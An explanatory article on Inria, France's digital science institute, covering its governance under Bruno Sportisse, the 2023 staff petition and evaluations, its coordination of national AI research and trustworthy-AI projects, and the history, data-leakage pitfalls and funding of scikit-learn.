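# Inria: who leads France's digital science institute, and its role in trustworthy AI

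## How Inria is governed and what Bruno Sportisse has changed

Inria is France's national research institute for digital science and technology. The state founded it as Iria in 1967 under the Plan Calcul, a government computing programme, and made it a national institute in 1979. Its scientists work on computer science, applied mathematics and automatic control, and produce a large share of French public research on artificial intelligence. The applied mathematician Bruno Sportisse has headed the institute since June 2018.

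Inria has its headquarters at Rocquencourt, near Paris, and nine research centres, from Lille to Sophia Antipolis on the Riviera. The best public source on its size is the *Rapport d’évaluation d’Inria* (2024) by Hcéres, the public authority that evaluates French universities and research bodies. At the end of 2022, 4,742 people worked on Inria's missions, of whom Inria employed 2,805 and its partners 1,937. Its executed budget that year was 260 million euros.

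The partners' employees are there because of how Inria organises research. Its basic unit is the project-team, a group of ten to twenty researchers and engineers with one scientific programme, usually shared with a university, an engineering school or another research body. Management creates each team for four years and can extend it to twelve at most. In December 2022 there were 220 teams, with 1,464 permanent researchers and lecturers. Inria paid 716 of them, so its head leads an institute where other employers pay most of the permanent scientists.

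The format is good for speed, and the time needed to set up a team fell from 17 months to nine between 2018 and 2022. The Hcéres committee (nine outside experts under Jean Chambaz, a former president of Sorbonne University) liked the format but had doubts about scale, including who coordinates two teams that work on neighbouring subjects and how groups of fifteen take on a problem that needs a hundred people. Inria's main answer so far is the "Défi", a four-year programme that joins several teams and costs about a million euros.

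### What the chief executive can decide

Inria is legally a public scientific and technological establishment, a type of state research body, supervised by the ministers for research and industry. The rules are in Articles R326-1 to R326-18 of the French research code (Légifrance, *Code de la recherche*, 2024). Decree 2023-1321 of 27 December 2023 added them to the code.

One person chairs Inria's board and runs the institute. To fill the post, the research minister publishes a call for candidates in the official gazette. A commission of four or six experts, half of them women, reads the applications, interviews at most six people and sends the two ministers a written opinion on each. The ministers then propose a candidate, who is appointed by decree for a five-year term that can be renewed once. The list of candidates is kept confidential.

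The chief executive has authority over all of Inria's departments and decides how to organise them. He manages the staff, authorises spending and appoints his deputies. After consulting the scientific council, he creates research centres and names their directors. He also sets the board's agenda and has the casting vote in a tie.

The board votes on the budget, the broad strategy and any subsidiary or shareholding, which matters for spin-offs such as Probabl, the company that develops the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its 21 members are the chief executive, seven ministry representatives, four people elected by staff, and nine people whom the research and industry ministers pick from science, industry, the world of work and the users of digital technology. Ministers thus choose 16 of the chief executive's 20 fellow members, and under the code published by Légifrance either supervising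 minister can also block most board decisions within 15 days. A chief executive with the support of both ministries can therefore carry on despite considerable staff opposition, as roughly happened in 2023.

Staff have more influence in the evaluation commission, which reviews project-teams and has a say in researchers' careers. They elect 20 of its 40 members. The chief executive appoints the other 20 and the commission's chair. The scientific council's chair proposes half of those 20 members, as well as the commission's chair.

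### Sportisse's programme

Sportisse studied at the École polytechnique and belongs to the state's corps of bridge and road engineers. He has a doctorate in applied mathematics and the qualification that French academics need to supervise research. Before 2018 he had worked in research, technology transfer, ministers' offices and companies. He took over Inria by presidential decree on 28 June 2018, according to the news site WebTimeMedias. François Sillion had been interim head since January, when Antoine Petit left to run the CNRS, France's large general research organisation.

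Sportisse was reappointed for a second term in August 2023, according to Hcéres. That five-year term would end in August 2028 and must be his last, because the code allows only one renewal.

The programme is in the contract of objectives and performance that Inria signed with the state for 2019–2023. Management said early on that the contract would be more than a formality, and called it the institute's "strategic compass". According to Inria's 2023 self-assessment for Hcéres, the contract's national aim is French scientific, technological and industrial leadership "in and through" digital technology, and its regional aim is to help build large research universities. The slogan for the national aim is digital sovereignty, which roughly means that France should be able to make and control the digital technology it depends on.

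From 2018 Inria favoured partnerships with French companies over close ties with the American technology giants, though individual researchers remained free to work with the giants (one research director splits her time between Inria and Google). It signed 16 strategic partnerships with French firms and set up six project-teams jointly with industry. It has kept to this policy since. In November 2026 Archimag (2026) reported a renewable five-year agreement with the French IT group Atos, whose subjects include robotics, cybersecurity and "physical AI" (AI that acts through machines in the physical world). Sportisse also opened Inria Startup Studio in 2019, which takes in would-be founders and funds them for a year.

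As a result of the regional aim, most centres were renamed "the Inria centre of" the local university. Between July 2021 and the end of 2022, Inria signed accompanying partnership contracts that covered joint hiring, joint teams and a joint approach to local authorities.

Supporting public policy has been one of Inria's legal missions since 2014, but the mission got its own deputy chief executive only in October 2022. The best-known product of this mission is the state's contact-tracing app, StopCovid (later TousAntiCovid), whose development Inria led. RegalIA, a pilot project that began in 2019, is closer to AI oversight. Its researchers look for ways to detect bias and unfair behaviour in large platforms' closed algorithms, and they advise bodies such as PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on those platforms. A separate mission for defence and security reports directly to Sportisse.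 The state has also made Inria the coordinator of research under the national AI strategy and a member of INESIA, the state's partnership for AI evaluation and security.

Sportisse inherited an institute that was short of staff. Under an earlier plan, Opt'in, management had set out to cut support staff by 11% between 2013 and 2020. Some 103 engineers and technicians left voluntarily between 2016 and 2018, and Inria's payroll headcount fell by 9% between 2014 and 2018. Sportisse dropped the plan. According to Hcéres, Inria then hired 182 young permanent researchers in five years, up from 99 in the previous five, and took on 113 engineers and technicians.

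### The petition of February 2023

On 13 February 2023, four months before the end of Sportisse's first term, the petition *Sauver l’INRIA !* (2023), "Save Inria!", called on the supervising ministers to end what it described as destructive management. Its 635 signatories wrote that trust between the staff and the chief executive had broken down for good.

By their own count, the 635 signatories of *Sauver l'INRIA !* included 33% of the permanent Inria researchers in research teams and 30% of the heads of project-teams, and 57% of teams had at least one signatory. They made up only about 13% of the 4,742 people who worked for Inria's missions. The revolt came mainly from established scientists, though 143 engineers and technicians joined it. The signatories included Gaël Varoquaux, Xavier Leroy and Gérard Huet, leading figures behind scikit-learn, the programming language OCaml and the proof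 assistant Coq, which Hcéres singled out for praise a year later.

They first charged that Sportisse had diverted the institute from its purpose by presenting it as "the armed wing of the State", with digital sovereignty as its first task. They also said that the word "research" was disappearing from the fronts of the centres and that the new website hid the research themes. They have a legal point, since the code lists eight missions, beginning with basic and applied research. Support for public policy comes seventh, and sovereignty does not appear. (The decree of December 2023 kept the 2014 list unchanged.) But the contract that put sovereignty at the centre was an agreement with the state, so if anyone has redirected the institute, the ministries did it along with Sportisse. The Hcéres committee noticed the same gap between law and practice, but it wanted the state to rewrite the missions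 to match the practice.

In computer science and AI, papers from Inria teams had the highest citation impact of any French institution in 2017–2020, about 10% above the world average for their field, though Stanford, Oxford and MIT scored roughly twice as high. But Inria now wins fewer grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists in open competition. It won 27 in 2014–2017 and 16 in 2018–2022, a fall from nearly seven a year to about three. French results in the same fields also declined, so Inria's management cannot be the whole explanation. Hcéres asked for a closer look at the causes but did not offer a diagnosis.

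The signatories recalled an initial target of 100 start-up projects a year and complained that Sportisse now congratulated himself on 100 in three years, many of them unrelated to Inria's research. Hcéres counted a similar number, 103 between September 2019 and December 2022. However, Inria had been advised in its previous evaluation, in 2019, to expand the start-up programme, open it to partners and accept lower selectivity, so some of the looseness the signatories disliked was in line with official advice. Their complaint about opaque costs is harder to dismiss, because the start-up studio had failed to raise enough money to grow, and the 2024 committee wondered how long Inria could keep it going without proper funding.

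The charge about peer evaluation is more serious for a research body. *Sauver l'INRIA !* accused management of repeated attacks on the evaluation commission. It said management had closed Delys, a team working on distributed systems, despite an excellent scientific review and bypassing the internal bodies. It also objected to an inquiry into conflicts of interest that Sportisse had launched. It said the president of the ethics council had contradicted him about the inquiry in a letter, after which the inquiry could only be seen as an attempt to destabilise the commission. Hcéres did not examine any of these cases, but its committee found the reviews of project-teams in good order. Inria had rebuilt the process in 2021, drew 75% of the experts from abroad and told them not to rely on publication counts. The committee also urged Inria to keep working on impartiality in promotions and scientific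 evaluations.

The longest list of complaints is about administration, and many of them stem from one piece of software. Around the start of 2022 Inria moved its personnel and finance systems to Eksae, which the signatories said was not ready. Staff had to enter the same data in parallel systems. Payslips stopped for five months, employees waited months for travel refunds, sometimes of thousands of euros, and over a hundred international experts who had reviewed project-teams were still waiting for their fees. By the signatories' account, management took note of the failures only in September 2022 and then offered relief measures, one of which had still not arrived three months later. The national coordinating occupational physician resigned. Management cited personal reasons, but *Sauver l'INRIA !* replied that he had told Sportisse plainly that management was preventing him from doing his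 job.

The evaluators were gentler about Eksae. They described a "complex" year and said Inria had to replace its old payroll system because it was obsolete. They also noted that several earlier evaluations had identified information systems as a weakness.

### The budget figures

The petition's financial claims are the easiest to check. Its signatories cited estimates of a 24 million euro deficit for 2022 (270 million in receipts against 294 million in spending) and a 27 million euro deficit for 2023 (307 million against 334 million). They said receipts had grown by 13% between 2018 and 2022, or 4% after inflation, while the number of employees had grown by 27%. They also quoted Sportisse as admitting in late 2022 that the budget policy was not tenable in the long run.

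The deficit for 2022 is less certain than these figures suggest, because Hcéres gives the executed budget as 260 million, which could be either spending or receipts. If it is spending, Inria spent 34 million less than the estimate and, with receipts as forecast, would have ended the year with a surplus of 10 million. If it is receipts, they were 10 million below the forecast and the deficit was larger than the signatories expected.

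The 27% growth is measured from 2018, the lowest point of the Opt'in years. Because the payroll had shrunk by 9% before then, it ended up about 16% above where it began. That is less alarming, but still a large increase to fund from receipts that had hardly risen in real terms.

The evaluators largely agreed with the signatories on the underlying worry. Inria had paid for its growth with its comfortable post-pandemic cash reserve and money from temporary national programmes, including France 2030, the state's 54-billion-euro investment plan. By the initial 2023 budget, payroll under the state's staffing ceiling was taking nearly 90% of the basic state grant, and Inria had been steadily using up the reserve. The Hcéres committee listed uncertain financial sustainability among the institute's weaknesses.

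### What the evaluators made of it

Hcéres still supported the strategy. Its committee interviewed people inside and outside Inria in October 2023, called the record of 2018–2022 remarkable and wanted the 2024–2028 contract to continue on the same lines. The university presidents it met all praised the new partnerships. Of the research organisations and university associations, only the CNRS dissented. Its representatives had reservations about how Inria ran national programmes, and said that Inria's dealings with universities had blocked coordination in shared laboratories. The committee mostly sided with Inria and found the CNRS's claim to fundamental research "hegemonic". It asked the state to resolve the dispute, warning that the whole strategy was otherwise at risk.

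The committee's praise did not extend to staff relations. It wrote that some staff remained reserved or even distrustful about the contract, the turn to public policy and sovereignty, and the reorganisation. It also found that changes had come so fast that nobody had taken the time to see what needed adjusting. Management openly acknowledged misunderstanding, opposition and at times strong resistance. It told the committee that it wanted to involve staff more widely in preparing the next contract and in deciding the pace of change. This was a concession of sorts to the people who had signed the petition in February, although the Hcéres report does not mention the petition and management conceded nothing on the strategy itself.

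Some of the problems were older. By 2023, Inria had carried out ten of the 16 recommendations from its 2019 evaluation and only partly carried out the other six. Sportisse's management had moved faster on external work than on internal administration. The completed recommendations included increasing the number of industrial partnerships and start-ups. Multi-year budgeting, a better information system and better internal communication were among those only partly completed, and these were the subjects of the petition's strongest complaints.

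The ten recommendations of 2024 again covered budgeting, information systems and the balance between women and men. The share of women among permanent staff had fallen from 40% to 39% between 2019 and 2021, and a third of project-teams had no permanent female member. Hcéres also asked Inria to stop reorganising for a while, clarify who does what, and involve all its internal bodies in following up the strategy. It asked the state for a multi-year financial commitment, arguing that Inria could not do everything in the contract with the same resources.

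The ministers effectively answered the petition by reappointing Sportisse six months later, two months before the evaluators' visit.

### The Court of Auditors' proposal

A more radical idea about Inria surfaced on 27 July 2026, when La Lettre's *Inserm, CNRS, Inria* (2026) revealed a confidential report by the Court of Auditors, which audits French public spending. The court reportedly recommends moving thousands of researchers from the large national research bodies into universities, and concentrating resources on an elite group of those universities, to simplify the organisation of public research.

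The Court can recommend this but cannot impose it. The effect on Inria would depend on who moves. Other institutions already employ about half of the permanent scientists in its project-teams. If the universities took over the rest (716 people at the end of 2022), Inria would still plan and coordinate digital research for the state as a programme agency, but it would have few permanent researchers of its own. Hcéres had also wanted Inria closer to the universities, but as a partner with its own scientists and a budget it could count on for several years.

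## How Inria coordinates French AI research

As a programme agency, Inria plans national research that many other institutions then carry out. The idea for these agencies comes from a report that Philippe Gillet, a university professor, gave the research minister in June 2023. The president announced the agencies that December, and early in 2024 the state assigned seven of them to six national research bodies. Inria became responsible for software and algorithms. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, became responsible for electronic components and digital infrastructure, as well as low-carbon energy.

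*Les agences de programmes* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes (France's Court of Auditors), describes the problem that the agencies are meant to fix. French universities and research bodies share laboratories but do not coordinate their strategies, so nobody has been able to set a common agenda for a field such as health or energy. The law has required a national research strategy since 2013, but the state has not had one since 2020.

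The agencies have no legal personality. The head of the host institution chairs the agency and appoints its directors, so Sportisse chairs Inria's agency. Sophie Proust was the agency's executive director in September 2025, when her presentation *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025) listed eleven programmes. Fabien Le Voyer ran the AI programme. Karteek Alahari was Inria's deputy scientific director for AI in early 2025, when Inria interviewed him and Le Voyer for *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025).

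The seven agencies together planned to employ about 75 full-time staff in 2025, more than two thirds of them at Inria's agency. The research ministry pays each agency except the space agency slightly under a million euros a year. That cannot cover the fifty or so salaries at Inria's agency, so most of the money presumably comes from Inria's own budget or from programme funds. Inria has also gone further than most other hosts, as it intends to turn the whole institute into a programme agency under a plan it agreed with the state in 2021. The 2023 petitioners were objecting to roughly this change when they wrote that Sportisse had diverted Inria from its purpose.

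The seven agencies have a weak legal basis. SNESUP (2026), a union of university staff, complains that they were set up quietly, with no change in law or regulation. The Cour des comptes considers this approach pragmatic because it saved time, but also wants the state to write the agencies into the statutes of their host institutions.

### From a state priority to a funded team

An AI research programme starts from the national AI strategy, which the government runs through a national coordinator. The coordinator is based in the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, and has little staff beyond a deputy. The coordinator also chairs monthly committees of ministries, funding bodies and Inria.

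According to Proust, the staff of Inria's agency look for emerging scientific fields, map the skills France needs and identify the partnerships a programme would require. They then draft the programme with other institutions. Each agency has a partners' committee of roughly 20 to 40 people, which acts as its board in practice. The Cour des comptes finds these committees cumbersome but necessary, because the partners have to trust an agency that is part of one of their rivals. A separate committee links each agency with the ministries, but it meets once a year and officials largely bypass it.

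The state then decides whether to pay, a process described in the Cour des comptes' companion report on AI, *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). The General Secretariat for Investment, which manages France 2030 for the prime minister, signs each investment decision. Investments above 15 million euros also need approval from the plan's executive committee and the prime minister, which takes several months. The state can also reverse course, as when it cancelled a 77-million-euro research programme on digital technology in education after more than two years of work, even though the prime minister had announced its launch.

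The ANR, the national research funding agency, is formally responsible for selecting the teams. It publishes a call, assembles an international jury, sends the prime minister a list of proposed winners, signs the contracts, pays the money and asks independent experts to review progress. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, follows similar steps for the schemes it runs, but without outside juries.

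However, the programmes that the agencies themselves propose contain few open calls. One example is AIKO, a programme on AI for scientists that Inria is designing with CIRAD, an agricultural research body. Its designers want to bring together existing French teams that work on language processing. Without a call, teams are presumably chosen during drafting, and Inria has far more influence over the drafting than over an ANR jury.

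Inria decides what to propose and who runs its agency, and it steers programmes once they are funded. It does not set their budgets, and it shares the steering of PEPR IA, the France 2030 research programme on AI, with the CEA and the CNRS. Its role in selection is growing. Since September 2025, Inria's agency and Bpifrance have run "Pionniers de l'IA" (AI Pioneers) for the state, a call for ambitious AI applications in fields such as robotics, health and energy, with a planned budget of 100 million euros, according to the government's site info.gouv.fr. Inria's agency also steers a 25-million-euro programme on the environmental footprint of digital technology, according to the same site.

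### From four institutes to nine clusters

The president announced the national AI strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. Inria dates its coordinating role from that year, while the Cour des comptes dates it from June 2019. In April 2019 an international jury picked four interdisciplinary AI institutes, known as 3IA, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with a total of 150 research chairs. Inria estimates that in four years the network and its partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year.

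The auditors had reservations about the choice because the jury had looked more at the proposed projects than at the strength of the institutions behind them, and so may have passed over major universities such as Paris-Saclay. The institutes were not fully under way until 2021, by which time some of their research plans risked being out of date.

For the second phase of the strategy, the state announced a new competition in November 2021 and committed the first money three years later. In between, it cut the budget from 450 to 360 million euros and the term from seven years to five. It chose nine "AI clusters", of which four are the old institutes, three grew up around individually funded research chairs, and two are new.

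| Cluster | Lead institution | Origin | State grant (million euros) | Private co-funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Paris Sciences et Lettres | 3IA | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI | Grenoble Alpes | 3IA | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC | Chairs | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne | Chairs | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Lorraine and Strasbourg | New | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Paris-Saclay | Chairs | 20 | 220% |
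| ANITI | Toulouse | 3IA | 20 | 20% |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur | Côte d'Azur | 3IA | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Rennes | New | 20 | 45% |

The state had asked for at least 20% from private partners, and most clusters got pledges for much more. If the percentages refer to the state grant, as the figures above 100% suggest, companies promised about 210 million euros in total. DATAIA and the Côte d'Azur, with two of the smallest grants, together account for two fifths of that.

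Universities and graduate schools lead all nine clusters, including PRAIRIE, which Inria led at first. Inria now coordinates them. In April 2024 the government renewed Inria's mandate for research and extended it to higher education, and a committee on both subjects has met every month since that autumn. In the Inria interview, Le Voyer wanted Inria to coordinate more strongly, so that each university's plans fit the national strategy.

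France's AI clusters trained 39,200 people in AI in 2023 and aim to train 101,600 a year by 2030. But their grants mostly pay for temporary jobs, and the Cour des comptes doubts that competitive calls for funding can sustain university courses, which need permanent teachers. Inria can point this out to the universities but cannot create permanent teaching posts for them.

### What "trustworthy AI" means in the research

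In European policy, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. Researchers need narrower properties that they can measure or prove, and much of the French work focuses on what one can guarantee about a system's behaviour before relying on it.

The main programme for coordinating French AI research is PEPR IA, which has a budget of 73 million euros. Its nine projects cover trustworthy and distributed AI, frugal and embedded AI (systems that need few resources or run inside devices such as vehicles), and the mathematics of AI. By the autumn of 2025 it had involved 150 researchers and recruited 150 doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of their papers, two thirds of them at leading venues, according to the Cour des comptes. That is a decent start for a programme that received its first money in October 2023, though the number of papers is weak evidence that any system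 has become safer.

Despite wide consultation, the programme's designers did not make generative AI a priority. They chose their themes starting in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. The state later funded generative AI through separate schemes.

In the Sharp project, the Ockham team in Lyon works on frugality and reliability together. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a large one. Sharp's researchers instead want learning algorithms that are frugal by design. As Alahari explained in the Inria interview, they also want mathematical control over how well the algorithms perform and how they cope with modelling errors. This control matters for trust because a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that nobody thought to test. Those assumptions may be wrong, so the algorithms also need to be robust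 to modelling errors.

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) presents FRAIME, a project outside PEPR IA that the institute's Rennes centre and Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre began in September 2025. Large language models work with probabilities and rarely come with formal guarantees, so manufacturers keep them out of many critical systems. FRAIME's researchers want to attach proofs to what an AI system proposes. They are also using AI to make proof software faster and more flexible, so that it can handle larger programs.

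This division of labour is attractive because nobody has to trust the language model if an independent checker can verify its output. It works best for code, where people can specify exactly what they want. A proof cannot show that the specification was right, and a request like "give this patient good advice" has no specification to check against.

Confiance.ai, an earlier state effort for industry, published more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online, at varying levels of maturity. In October, LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reported that Inria had since launched a 13.5-million-euro research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems.

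### Auditing platforms from outside

Guarantees of this kind require access to the system, but RegalIA, Inria's project on platforms' closed algorithms, has to work without it. Benoît Rottembourg leads the project, whose researchers develop algorithms, data sets and software to identify how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb behave, particularly when they set prices and rank offers. PEReN and other public authorities ask the researchers to assess particular practices. According to Inria, these authorities include the Court of Auditors, which also audits Inria.

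An outside auditor can generally use only what a platform shows its users. The standard method is to send many requests that differ in one respect, such as the same hotel search from two kinds of account, and record the prices and the order of the results. If the results differ consistently and everything else was equal, the auditor can infer that the algorithm reacts to the difference between the requests. The requests have to go out at almost the same time because prices and availability keep changing.

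The motive is much harder to establish. A hotel may drop down the list because it pays a lower commission or because fewer people click on it, and both can produce the same ranking. A platform that recognises the auditor's requests could also answer them differently. Outside audits are therefore good at finding suspicious patterns but weaker at proving intent. To prove intent, a regulator usually needs the company's own records.

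### The 2026 paper on agentic AI

Programme agencies should also anticipate future developments for the government. In July 2026, Inria (2026) presented its agency's policy paper on agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out actions with some autonomy. A multidisciplinary working group surveyed companies and held five workshops with more than 80 participants from universities, government and business in all the G7 countries. The paper contributed to the work of the G7's digital working group, which France chaired that year.

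Inria ranked its nine recommendations by urgency:

1. Ensure strategic autonomy, by diversifying suppliers and developing national agentic systems.
2. Agree on a working definition of agentic AI that regulators can use.
3. Fund research more flexibly and give researchers access to advanced tools.
4. Adapt laws such as the AI Act, and settle who is responsible among developers, deployers and users.
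5. Base governance on expected social, labour and environmental effects.
6. Create a common energy rating for models and multi-agent systems.
7. Address the cybersecurity risks specific to agents.
8. Study the effects on workers, including the loss of skills.
9. Educate the public.

Strategic autonomy is the first of the paper's nine headings, which is unsurprising because Inria's contract with the state centres on digital sovereignty. This opening is slightly awkward for a G7 paper, since Europe depends most on American suppliers. The order is also debatable on safety grounds. The working group discussed control and the prevention of harm, but none of the headings is about keeping agents under control, and cybersecurity is only seventh. A French-made agent can go wrong in the same ways as an American one, so autonomy would improve safety mainly if it gave public evaluators better access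 to the systems.

### The Court of Auditors on the national strategy

The Cour des comptes reviewed the whole AI strategy in November 2025. It estimates that the state committed just under 1.3 billion euros in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, nearly half of it for research. Officials had great difficulty reconstructing even these figures. For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the state planned about 1.06 billion euros, a third less than it had announced. The accounts for this phase are better, and they show that the state spent the money slowly. By 30 June 2025, six months before the phase ended, it had committed 830 million euros and paid out 289 million, or 27% of the budget. It had paid out a fifth of the budget for research and higher education.

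The auditors nevertheless call the research part a success. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, and ranked third in the world for AI research, training and infrastructure in 2023. In the Global AI Index, which covers AI more widely, France rose from thirteenth place in September 2024 to fifth a year later. The second phase can explain little of that rise, because the clusters received their first commitments only in November 2024. The public supercomputer Jean Zay grew from 16 petaflops in 2019 to 126 after its latest extension (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second), but researchers request more than five times the computing time available.

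The failures were mostly outside research. The auditors found that the strategy had done little to help ordinary companies adopt AI, to adapt education or to modernise the administration. The BigScience project produced Bloom, a language model about as good as its contemporary GPT-3, but the auditors regret that nobody organised the companies and money that could have turned it into a product.

The Cour des comptes strongly criticises the coordination. More than twenty bodies had a direct role in the first phase, some without a clearly defined job, and the managers gradually stopped tracking progress indicators. The second phase remained complex. In research, the national coordinator, Inria and the ANR still had problems dividing roles and sharing information. The Cour des comptes cites Inria's unsettled role in monitoring the clusters as an example, but mainly blames these problems on the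 way France 2030 works. It also credits Inria, along with Bpifrance and the successive coordinators, with an essential role in connecting French researchers, start-ups and investors.

The auditors propose a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies. Inria's agency would run research, training and innovation under the secretariat, and the state would rely more on centrally managed projects and less on scattered calls for proposals. This would clarify Inria's role and probably strengthen it within research, but it would also place the institute under a stronger authority. Nine of the ten recommendations name Inria among the bodies that should act. The auditors sent their draft findings to those concerned and held several hearings in September 2025 before finalising the text.

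The auditors wanted the secretariat by the end of 2025. Instead, the coordinator's post was empty from July 2025 to March 2026, according to the right-wing MP Antoine Valentin in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government from July 2026. He cites the auditors' report for this, but it came out in November 2025, so it cannot be the source for the full eight months. The arrival of a new coordinator suggests that the government has kept the old arrangement, at least for now. The auditors had also judged the funding announced for the third phase far below that of the first two, but Valentin says the government announced a further 655 million euros from France 2030 in June 2026.

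## How scikit-learn is built, governed and paid for

France had a good model in Bloom but no company to turn it into a product. The state has tried to do better with scikit-learn, a free Python library of machine-learning methods developed largely at Inria. Programmers use it to train models on tables of data, for example to predict which card payments are fraudulent or when a machine will break down.

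David Cournapeau started scikit-learn in 2007 on a Google Summer of Code scholarship, and Matthieu Brucher worked on it later that year for his thesis. In 2010 Fabian Pedregosa, Gaël Varoquaux, Alexandre Gramfort and Vincent Michel, all of Inria, took over and made the first public release on 1 February, according to scikit-learn's *About us* page. Inria paid Pedregosa to work on the library full time from 2010 to 2012, according to an early scikit-learn page. In 2011 Pedregosa and 15 co-authors, including Cournapeau and Brucher, published the standard reference, "Scikit-learn: Machine Learning in Python", in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Varoquaux and Gramfort are still maintainers, and Varoquaux also heads SODA, a project-team at Inria's Saclay centre.

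Scikit-learn's downloads stood at 1.5 billion in January 2025, when Caulier (2025), in *Software Heritage et Scikit-learn, ou la « bibliothèque d’Alexandrie » du code source*, reported that the library was ahead of Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. The total reached 2.5 billion in October 2025, and in March 2026 Yann Lechelle, the head of Probabl, put it at nearly four billion. These totals are a poor guide to the number of users, because servers often download a fresh copy each time they rebuild a program. Taken at face value, they imply that monthly downloads nearly tripled within about a year, which is surely faster than the number of data scientists grew. The library's users include large companies such as Spotify, Booking.com, JP Morgan and BNP Paribas.

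Scikit-learn is mainly for tabular and numerical data. It includes some small neural networks, but it is not a tool for training or testing frontier language models. Lechelle made the same distinction in The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, saying that language models mostly deal with text and handle tabular data very inefficiently, if at all. Scikit-learn therefore matters for trustworthy AI mainly through the ordinary predictive models that banks, hospitals and factories run.

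### Fit, transform, predict

Every method in scikit-learn is an object with the same few operations. *Fit* learns from data, *predict* applies what was learned to new rows and returns answers, and *transform* changes the data, for example by putting all columns on the same scale. A programmer can therefore replace one kind of model with another by changing a line or two.

A programmer who transforms the training data must transform new data in the same way, which is easy to forget. In an example from scikit-learn's guide to common pitfalls, a model's mean squared error is 62.8 when the programmer rescales only the training data, and 0.9 when they rescale the test data too. To help prevent this mistake, the library provides pipelines, which chain the steps into one object. Calling *fit* on a pipeline fits each step in order on the training data, and calling *predict* applies those steps to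 new data without refitting them.

Data leakage is more dangerous than forgetting to rescale because it makes a model look good rather than bad. It happens when someone builds a model with information that will not be available when the model makes real predictions, usually by accidentally including test data in the training.

The guide demonstrates leakage with 200 rows of data, each containing 10,000 random numbers and a random label, 0 or 1. The numbers are unrelated to the labels, so no model should be right more than half the time. In the wrong version, the programmer uses all 200 rows to pick the 25 columns most closely associated with the labels, then splits the rows into training and test sets and trains a model, which scores 0.76 on the test set. In the right version, the programmer splits the rows first and picks the columns using only the training set, and the score falls to 0.5.

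The 0.76 comes from luck. Over 200 rows, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.07 with the labels, but the best 25 out of 10,000 will all be above roughly 0.2. If the programmer picks those 25 using every row, they also happen to match the labels in the test rows, which raises the model's test score. Picking them using only the training rows prevents this, because the chance matches don't carry over to the test rows.

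A pipeline that contains both the column selection and the model also scores 0.5, and the programmer no longer has to remember the right order of steps. Cross-validation, which repeats the procedure over several splits, gives an average of 0.43. That is a little low, but chance could explain it with 200 rows.

A hospital that made the first mistake could approve a model that scored 76% accuracy in testing but did no better than chance on patients. The library does not prevent this, since the incorrect code runs without an error message. A pipeline also cannot catch leakage that is already in the data, such as when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets.

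### From public salaries to private investors

For years, scikit-learn depended on volunteers, research grants and public salaries. Companies then began to contribute through a consortium at the Inria Foundation, where sponsors and the open-source community agreed on priorities. Varoquaux spent more than a decade raising this money. In a 2024 blog post, he wrote that fundraising was so hard because software companies usually profit by making it difficult for customers to leave, while scikit-learn's developers had worked to make the library independent and easy to use. He complained that the companies behind commercial products such as Splunk and Amazon's SageMaker make money from free software like scikit-learn and give nothing back.

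Around 2021 the government offered Inria much more. Varoquaux said it promised "dozens of millions of Euros" if Inria found private investment and had a plan for surviving without the state. In May 2022 the government formally tasked Inria with developing a set of open software covering the whole cycle of data and models. Varoquaux admitted that business planning was not his strength. He and François Goupil, the consortium's chief operating officer, turned to Lechelle, who had run the French cloud provider Scaleway.

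The result was a company, Probabl, and a public programme, P16. Lechelle and about a dozen co-founders, most of them Inria researchers, set up Probabl in 2023. In February 2024 Inria's whole scikit-learn team moved there, and Probabl took over the consortium's mission and existing sponsors. P16 stayed at Inria. It launched publicly on 12 September 2024, with Probabl as strategic partner, according to SCAI's *Launch of P16* (2024). In *P16* (2025), programme director Souihel describes a five-year effort to do for other open-source AI libraries, from data preparation to model development, what public support did for scikit-learn.

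Probabl raised 13 million euros in October 2025, bringing its total to 18.5 million, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed* (2025). The French venture capital firm Serena led the round with Capital Fund Management, a hedge fund that uses scikit-learn. Mozilla Ventures also invested, as did French Tech Souveraineté, a state fund that Bpifrance runs under France 2030. The state and Inria are both shareholders, though Sifted does not give the size of their stakes. By Varoquaux's figure, the state promised the wider project more than Probabl has raised in total, and some of what Probabl raised is also public money.

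Probabl has to make its money from services and add-ons. It sells support and certification for scikit-learn, and its first paid product, Skore, helps teams of data scientists manage their models together. In October 2025 a bank, a pharmaceutical company and a luxury group were testing Skore, and Lechelle planned a commercial release for early 2026. Probabl has also agreed with Intel to speed up scikit-learn on Intel's hardware, according to the notes for the Code for Thought podcast *From research to startup*.

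### Lechelle's case for companies

On 26 March 2026 Lechelle testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies on behalf of Eurostack, an association of European technology companies. The transcript is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2026). He cited an estimate that 260 billion euros a year leaves Europe for foreign digital suppliers. He argued that European alternatives exist but stay small because too few customers buy from them, and that redirecting even 1 to 3% of the money would double or triple their revenue.

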